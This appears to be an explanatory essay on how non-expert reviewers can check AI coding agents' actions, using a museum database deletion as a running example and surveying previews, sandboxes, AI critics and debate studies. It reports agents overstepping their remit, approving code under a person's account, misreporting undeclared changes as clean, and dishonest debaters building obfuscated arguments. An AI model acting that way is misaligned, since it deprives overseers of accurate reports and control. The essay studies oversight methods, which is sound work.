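She can object to this request without knowing what a dead tuple is. She asked for a faster database, but the request would remove a quarter of the donation records, which she knows the museum must keep.

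The harness can get these numbers from a transaction, a group of commands that the database can cancel as a whole:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT count(*) FROM donations;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_booking < '2025-12-01';
SELECT count(*) FROM donations;
ROLLBACK;
```

The last line cancels the deletion. The harness leaves out the vacuum command because PostgreSQL cannot run it inside a transaction, and it only removes leftover data anyway.

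A preview can still mislead if it covers too little. If the harness counted only customers, the office manager would see an accurate figure of 4,200 and no sign of the donations. The preview should therefore cover every table, not just those the agent mentions. The harness should also produce the preview itself, because a preview written by the agent would be another description the office manager couldn't check.

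Showing a sample of the affected records seems friendlier than showing totals, but it can easily miss the harm. Suppose that 120 of the 4,200 customers had made the 310 donations. A random sample of ten customers would include at least one donor only about a quarter of the time:

1 − (4,080/4,200)¹⁰ ≈ 0.25.

The harness could improve the odds by listing first the customers who have other records attached to them.

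The data can also change between the preview and the real deletion. To guard against this, the harness can repeat the counts when it runs the approved command and cancel everything if they no longer match the preview.

### Dry runs, diffs and plans

The museum's preview is a dry run, which shows what a command would do without doing it. Many programs that copy or clean up files have this option. The reviewer must still understand the items on the list and know whether it is complete. A dry run might list 300 files for deletion without showing that another program needs one of them to start.

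A diff shows exactly what text changed, but the reviewer has to work out what the new text will do when it runs. The developers who missed planted security flaws could see the code. Agents can also make this work harder by changing more than necessary. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that agents' changes are consistently longer than the reference solutions to the same tasks.

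Wang and colleagues recommend visual previews and interactive summaries for people who don't program. The office manager could judge the appearance of the museum's booking page from two screenshots, taken before and after a change, but they wouldn't show whether the page now sends visitors' card numbers to the wrong place.

Software can also compare the list of files before and after the work, which reveals changes the agent didn't mention. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied such a system in their own projects. Each task listed the files the agent was allowed to change. After each block of tasks, a coordinating agent compared the project folder with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found an undeclared change.

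The coordinating agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Most came from requests the authors made during the work or from files written by other software. The agent stopped in only four of the 11 cases, and it recorded some other undeclared changes as clean. The check also couldn't detect changes outside the project folder, and it could miss a second change to a file that an earlier task was allowed to edit. Even with a perfect inventory, the reviewer would learn only which files had changed and would still have to find out what they now do.

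A plan describes the work before it starts, often in ordinary language. Writing down the limits of a task may restrain the agent. In a pilot test that Abdo and Brom cite, an agent acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs when its instructions didn't state what was in and out of scope, and in none when they did.

But a plan is still the agent's account of what it intends to do, so the reviewer must also check whether the agent kept to it. An approval recorded under a person's name may also have come from an agent. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study of a financial technology company that required someone other than the author to approve each code change. In 71 of 263 cases, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

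### Trying it on a copy

A sandbox with a copy of the system lets the reviewer try out the result. The office manager could open the copied database, search for a regular donor and find the record gone, but only if she thinks to search for one. She also has to know how the copy differs from the real system, since a command that is harmless on a nearly empty test database may do damage on the full one.

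Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe how a person without software training used this approach. She ran a healthcare practice's platform, which coding agents had built for her. The agents couldn't touch the live data. After automated tests and a review by a separate agent, each change went to a private copy of the platform, where she tried it before deciding whether to release it.

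This worked well for things she could see, such as a page or a scheduling step. The clearest failures were in things she knew about only through other software. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so a check that never ran was not counted.

She responded by testing the tests. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. When a test was supposed to catch a certain failure, she had that failure recreated to see whether the test detected it. A reviewer who can name the failure she is worried about can use this method without reading code. It is especially useful when the agent wrote both the code and the tests, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, such tests are not independent evidence.

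The case covers one person and one platform, and Ferris and Bonilla didn't measure whether her system had fewer defects than others.

### Making the action reversible

An undo makes a mistake less harmful, so the reviewer can reasonably spend less time on each request, even though it doesn't help her spot the mistake. The museum's agent could move old customer records and everything attached to them into an archive, and delete the archive after 90 days. If someone noticed within that time that the donations were gone, the museum could restore them.

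The office manager would have to know when the undo expires and compare that with how long a mistake might stay hidden. An undo that expires after 90 days won't help if the tax authority asks for the donation records two years later. She would also have to know what the undo covers, because restoring a database doesn't recall an email or retrieve leaked data. She would need some reason to believe the undo works, such as a successful test restore. The healthcare platform's backup monitors would have reassured her, but they would have given her no good reason to believe a restore would work.

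Anthropic's guide tells the model to pause for the user before a destructive or irreversible action, but this helps only if the model recognizes that the action is destructive or irreversible. An agent that has mistaken customers' records for leftover data might not pause. A safer harness would classify certain commands, such as deletions from a live database, as irreversible regardless of the agent's own assessment.

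### Judging a query without reading it

Researchers don't seem to have tested how many harmful deletions people catch with a preview like the museum's. The closest experiments concern queries, which read data without changing it.

Without extra help, people who can't read SQL can check a query only by looking at whether its result seems reasonable (*SQLucid*, 2024). In the study for *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023), 14 of 24 participants said queries were hard to understand and validate with two older tools. One wrote, "I couldn't tell instantly if the queries were wrong", and had gone back to check the data by hand. Most participants liked a newer tool that explained each step in plain language.

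In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had 11 university students judge SQL queries without any explanation of the code. The students had never used SQL and weren't studying computer science. For each of 240 questions, Codex, an early coding model, wrote several candidate queries. Software then searched for a tiny database on which the candidates gave different results, and the students picked the result that answered the question.

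In one example, a query was supposed to return the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. Instead, it listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, and returned the names on both lists. Even experts can overlook that mistake in the code, but anyone can see it with a tiny database that contains an Alice Jones with a dog and an Alice Smith with a cat. The query returns "Alice", although neither Alice has both pets.

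The students picked the right result 72% of the time. The software combined their choices, usually from two or three students per question, with Codex's preferences to select a query. That query was correct for 75% of the questions, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice. The database experts who first wrote queries for these questions were also right 75% of the time.

So people who can't read a program can help judge it if someone chooses the right example. But the task was easier than approving an agent's command. The databases held about eight records on average, so the students could work out the answer themselves. They also saw several different results, so they knew there was something to decide, while an approval prompt presents a single action.

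The method also depends on the candidate commands producing different results. At the museum, the software could present the office manager with an example of three customers, one of them a donor, and a choice of what should remain after the cleanup. The manager would surely keep the donation. But if every candidate command deleted donations along with customers, the results would not differ and the software would not present this choice.

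### Blocks and restatements

The students who judged queries in blocks could read SQL, but the method suggests how to divide the work between software and people. The software splits a query into blocks, each a smaller query, and confirms that together they reproduce the original exactly, including any mistakes. A language model writes a requirement for each block without seeing that block's code, so it can't just describe what the code does. The reviewer then judges whether each block meets its requirement.

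For example, a query might look for unusually small orders, defined as those below 20% of the average quantity for the product ordered. If the query leaves out the link to the product, it uses the average for all products instead. The threshold still looks sensible when the reviewer reads the query as a whole. When the query is split into blocks, the reviewer can read that one block should calculate the threshold for a given product, and see that its code doesn't take a product as input.

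The students also found the mistake in nine of their ten correct rejections, and they accepted all the correct queries with either method. If the judgements were independent, a gap as large as 4 versus 10 out of 11 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But the students took almost twice as long on the wrong queries with blocks.

Zhang and colleagues then tested a current AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 243 wrong and 62 correct queries. It judged each query in three ways, both whole and in blocks.

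| How the AI judged the query | Wrong ones rejected, whole | Wrong ones rejected, blocks | Correct ones rejected, whole | Correct ones rejected, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | 61 | 97 | 6 | 8 |
| Restated the query as a plain question and compared it with the original question | 43 | 153 | 3 | 26 |
| Ran the query on invented data and compared the result with the expected answer | 188 | 220 | 33 | 46 |

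Plain restatements of whole queries caught only 18% of the mistakes. The judge missed 200 wrong queries this way, and it gave 89 of them the highest possible score for similarity to the original question. A restatement can easily leave out the one detail that makes a query wrong, so anyone who relies on a plain summary may miss the mistake.

Running the queries caught far more mistakes, but partly because the judge rejected more queries overall, including more than half of the correct ones. Showing a query in blocks can also hide mistakes. The judge caught 13 wrong queries only when it read them whole, in some cases because each step looked right alone and the mistake was in how the steps were combined.

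### Choices that the result doesn't reveal

A correct calculation can answer a different question from the one the user had in mind. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) give the example of an average rental price per day for two films in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*. Both films rent for $6, one for two days and the other for six. Averaging their daily prices of $3 and $1 gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average rental period of four days gives $1.50. Both figures are plausible, and neither shows how the model calculated it.

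Xu and colleagues gave four current models 204 requests that left such a choice open and told them to state their assumptions and offer alternatives. Their answers mentioned the choice in only 38–70% of cases. The models usually could have calculated the other version, since they did so correctly when asked directly. In another setup, a separate step first decided whether a request was ambiguous, and the model then answered each reading on its own. Compared with giving a single answer, this raised the share of open requests for which users got an answer for every reading by 29 to 63 percentage points.

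The museum's preview has the same gap. "Last booking" could mean the day a customer made the booking or the day of the visit. If a couple booked the hall in November 2025 for a wedding in January 2027, the agent's command would delete their record under the first reading and keep it under the second. The office manager can't tell from the number 4,200 which reading the agent chose, so the preview should state the reading and show a customer whose record would be deleted under only one of them.

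### When a computer checks the proof

In mathematics, a reader can already rely on a proof she can't follow. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every step. The check works however dense the proof is, and whether or not an AI wrote it. The reader still has to understand the theorem and trust the checking program and the basic assumptions.

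Programmers rely on software in a similar way. Ferris and Bonilla recall that FORTRAN, introduced in 1957, translated programs into machine instructions automatically. As reading those instructions became impractical, people turned to standard test programs and to proofs that the translation was correct. But such a translator starts from an exact program, while an agent often starts from a loose request such as "speed up the database". Someone has to state precisely what the agent should do before anyone can prove that it did so.

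For the museum, let *D* be the set of donation records before the command and *D*′ the set afterwards. The theorem to prove might be

*D* ⊆ *D*′,

which means that every record in the first set is also in the second. The agent's actual command would fail this test, because 310 records would be missing.

The theorem's value depends on its definitions. If two records count as the same whenever their ID numbers match, a command that set every donation to zero would pass, and the museum would lose the amounts despite a valid proof. A theorem can also be useless because it depends on a false condition. "If no donation belongs to a deleted customer, the command removes no donations" is true, but here some donations do belong to deleted customers. Any such proof is also about a mathematical description of the database, so that description has to include the rule that deletes donations along with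 their donors.

A proof reduces the reviewer's task to judging a short statement, but she can still get that wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares human review of AI with interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover before deciding whether to accept its claim. Unlike the ideal verifier, a person may misjudge even a check laid out for her.

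The office manager could probably judge the sentence "Every donation record will still be there afterwards, with the same donor, date and amount," but not whether the formal theorem means the same thing. If the agent wrote that sentence, it is another description she can't check, and someone who reads the formal language would have to compare it with the theorem.

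## Can an expert or AI adviser supply the knowledge the reviewer lacks?

A reviewer who doesn't understand a request can look things up, but this helps very little on hard technical questions. In 2023, Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. Skilled non-experts could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average, but they got 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). People with a doctorate in the field, or working towards one, got 65%, or 74% without the questions they later recognized as flawed.

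Each question had four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

Most jargon is easier to look up than the answer to a GPQA question. The museum's office manager could look up "dead tuples" in a minute, but she still wouldn't know whether the command deletes donations, or that she needs to find out how the museum's own tables are linked.

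Searching can also make people surer of a wrong answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They were right about 74% of the time and GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done just as well by accepting all its answers without checking them.

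Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. Half the participants also received questions to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer, but they did no better than the others. When the answer was wrong, specialists thought only 39% of these questions would point a non-expert in the right direction.

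Instead of searching, the reviewer can send the request to a human specialist or to an AI critic, a model that points out flaws in another model's work. She can also have two AI systems argue opposite sides before she decides, a method researchers call debate.

### Critics find more flaws and invent some

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in short pieces of Python code that ChatGPT had written, and trained a model, CriticGPT, to find them. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per review.

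According to the researchers, the human reviewers missed problems mainly because they made fewer comments, and secondarily because they lacked some knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries. Even an experienced programmer may therefore need a specialist's help with some code.

The critics also reported far more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some but less often added their own. Together they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. But the contractors could program, so they had some chance of recognizing an imaginary bug.

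In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. The other 76% of its warnings were false or minor. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a substantially lower rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT evidently found real problems that people had missed, although some contractors may have given lower ratings only because its critique was persuasive.

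Newer models still invent flaws. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers for scientific papers, reports cases of models criticizing figures they had never received. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, questioned whether a caption mentioning a "z-axis" fitted two-dimensional plots it couldn't see. Such comments were rare, but a reviewer without the relevant knowledge would find them as hard to check as the agent's own account.

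A critic's warning is easier to check if it points to the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant for courts that rule on debt-collection cases in which the defendant never responds. It compares the case file with a list of legal requirements, flags any that the file doesn't meet and highlights the relevant passages. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those who worked unaided, and 25.9% faster. On requirements that took a lot of searching, it reduced errors by up to 62%.

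The law students presumably understood the highlighted passages, so the assistant mainly saved them from searching through about 55 pages per case. Such an assistant would help a programmer more than the office manager, who might not understand the highlighted table definition that links donations to customers.

A person and an AI can also do better together than either does alone, even if the person catches none of the AI's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who could chat with a model answered more factual questions correctly than people or the model did alone. Accuracy was highest when people didn't chat with the model at all. A likely explanation is that they answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a reviewer knows 30% of the answers and the model gets 70% right on every kind of question. Together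 they get 79% right (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), though she catches none of the model's mistakes on the questions she can't answer.

### Two AI systems argue before the reviewer

Supporters of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, and that the argument will narrow to something the reviewer can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that proposes a complex code change. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI goes through the calculation to defend the function, and the opponent disputes a step that relies on an outside code library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system uses a different version. The reviewer can settle this by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

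*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known human trial of AI debate. Human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. Two AI debaters who had the full story argued for different answers over three rounds. Software marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those. Judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% unaided. In earlier research, people who could read the story scored 89%.

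But these judges lacked a text, which is different from lacking expertise. They would have understood the story if they had read it, and each verified quotation gave them a piece of it. The office manager can already see the whole command. A genuine quotation from the PostgreSQL manual wouldn't help her much if she couldn't tell whether it applied to the museum's database. Software can confirm that a sentence appears in a manual, but the reviewer still has to judge what follows from it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that access to information is only one advantage an AI may have over its judge.

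Two newer trials tested debate on claims about the real world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, with debaters that could cite reference sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and were given no hidden text, and non-experts judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. All three trials also tested a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

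| Trial | Correct before or without help → after one adviser | Correct before or without help → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

In Carro and colleagues' debate group, the judges' initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers made sure that about half the judges held a false belief about the general topic. Debate corrected some of these beliefs. After the debate, 53 of 92 judges (57.6%) were right, but guessing would give a result at least that far from 50% about 18% of the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting groups discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

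A single adviser can mislead a reviewer who was initially right. In Rahman and colleagues' trial, judges who started with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when the adviser argued against it. Judges who started with a wrong answer switched about three-quarters of the time when the adviser argued for the right one. People were somewhat better at following good advice than at resisting bad advice.

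Comparing debate with an adviser that must defend a wrong answer half the time favors debate, however, because a real adviser would recommend whatever it thought was right. Recchia and colleagues know of no public test in which any such oversight method helped human judges more than a leading model that chose its own answer did. In their pilot with GPT-3.5, people who chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, and those who also read its arguments for both options were right 73% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time.

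Experiments with AI judges suggest one reason why debate helps only in some settings. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), found that it helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge was able to check the critic's points. Further rounds of rebuttal made no difference. The judges also did much worse when the critic was mistaken, so they were probably adopting its opinion much of the time. If human reviewers do the same, debate gives them a second opinion from a capable AI but doesn't make them better able to judge that opinion.

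### An error that nobody can find

Debate also fails if the honest side can't find the mistake. Suppose an agent proposes moving the museum's records to a new database system, and argues in 200 steps that every record will survive. One step is wrong. The opposing AI has good reason to think the conclusion is false, because it has seen similar moves lose records, but it can't find the wrong step.

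If the office manager has someone check 20 steps at random, there is a 10% chance that they include the wrong one. Otherwise, she learns that those 20 steps are correct, while an opponent insists that there is a mistake somewhere. The result would be the same if the argument were sound and the opponent were lying. She may lose records if she trusts the argument, but if she always trusts the opponent, he can defeat any long argument by vaguely claiming that it contains a mistake.

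Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factors below some value X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor.

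The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. It can build such an argument by choosing supporting claims that are each probably true if its answer is right, but have only about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000. The argument then almost certainly contains a false claim, but nobody knows which one.

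Barnes and Christiano, who ran debates between people, believed such arguments were possible for every physics question they had been studying. They also point out that experts can be justifiably confident of many things they couldn't prove to a layperson, step by step, in a reasonable time. Some expert judgement comes from experience with similar cases and doesn't break down into steps the office manager could check.

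### Asking the doubter for probabilities

Prover–estimator debate is an attempt to solve this problem. The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims. The estimator gives the probability that each claim is true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a claim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They break that claim down in the same way, and continue until a person can judge what remains.

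Suppose that an argument needs eight claims to be true and one is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 7/8. If the prover picks one and bets that 7/8 is too low, it gains 1/8 if the claim is true and loses 7/8 if it is false. On average it gains

(7/8 × 1/8) − (1/8 × 7/8) = 0.

The prover therefore can't benefit from a flaw it can't locate. The estimator can also state that exactly one of the eight claims is false, which means the argument fails.

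But an estimator could use small doubts to defeat sound arguments too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to errors in any claim. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

An argument that needs all eight claims has a ρ of 8, because a 1% doubt about each can add up to an 8% doubt about the conclusion. Now suppose that two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. These factors can multiply at each level of the breakdown, reaching 512 in the first case and 64 in the second after three levels.

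"Every donation record will survive" is fragile in this sense, because one wrong step is enough to lose records. As a precaution, the method rejects such an argument even if it is sound. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply many tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. They also assume the honest prover can correctly answer every smaller question it raises.

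The method is also a way to train AI systems, and it guarantees only that honest provers earn more than dishonest ones on average over many debates. A reviewer still can't be certain who is right in a particular debate. The mathematics is also recent. A July 2026 revision corrected an error that three new coauthors had found in the main theorem, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the stability condition further.

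*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first practical test, which went badly. Guan and Hou trained small Llama models to play both roles on reading-comprehension questions, with a stronger AI in place of the human judge. Training didn't reliably make the estimator's probabilities more accurate, and it hardly changed the prover's behavior. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave all of them probabilities near 50%. Larger models might do better. Guan and Hou didn't plant any hard-to-find flaws, so it is still unknown whether the method solves the problem it was designed for.

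### When is a specialist worth the cost?

A human specialist can say "don't run this" without proving it to the reviewer, but specialists are expensive and can become overloaded. Worledge and colleagues report that the Los Angeles court sends its staff as many as 30,000 debt-collection requests a year for review. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, or up to 2,000 hours a year. The law students who checked past cases for the researchers took 14.1 minutes on average, and at that pace 30,000 requests would take about 7,000 hours. Of 188 requests that the court had granted, 4% had major defects that should have prevented any judgment. Sending all of an agent's requests to a specialist may therefore just move the inattention from the reviewer to the specialist.

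The reviewer can approve a request, refuse it or refer it to a specialist. Let *p* be the chance that it is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful request goes through, and *B* the benefit lost if she refuses a harmless one. A specialist costs *c* per request, stops a share *s* of the harmful ones and, for simplicity, never refuses a harmless one. The expected costs are:

| Decision | Expected cost |
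|---|---|
| Approve | *pL* |
| Refuse | (1 − *p*)*B* |
| Refer | *c* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* |

Suppose losing the donation records would cost the museum $5,000, a faster database is worth $200, and a specialist charges $30 and stops 90% of harmful requests. Referring the request to the specialist is cheapest if the chance of harm is between about 0.7% and 24%. She should approve the request if the chance is lower, and refuse it and ask the agent for a safer way to do the job if the chance is higher.

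If only 5 in 1,000 requests are harmful, referring all 1,000 to the specialist would cost $30,000 and prevent an expected loss of $22,500. An AI critic could make referral worthwhile by choosing which requests to send. If it flagged 80% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, the specialist would review about 104 requests for about $3,100 and prevent an expected loss of $18,000. The critic's false alarms matter less here than if they went to the office manager, because the specialist can recognize them.

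These figures are invented, and there seems to be no trial of how well referral works for agents' requests. Carro and colleagues' results give some idea of whether reviewers could choose which cases to refer. After the debates, 61.3% of all individual judgements were correct. Of the 27.6% made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were correct. A reviewer who referred every case below that level would refer nearly three-quarters of her cases and still be wrong about a quarter of the rest.

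A reviewer who has confidently misunderstood a request won't refer it to an adviser, so it would be safer to require referral for certain kinds of action, such as any deletion from a live database.

The office manager should also ask the database specialist a specific question, such as whether the command will remove any donation records, so that the specialist knows what to check. If she forwards only the command, the specialist may just confirm that it will delete old customers as intended.
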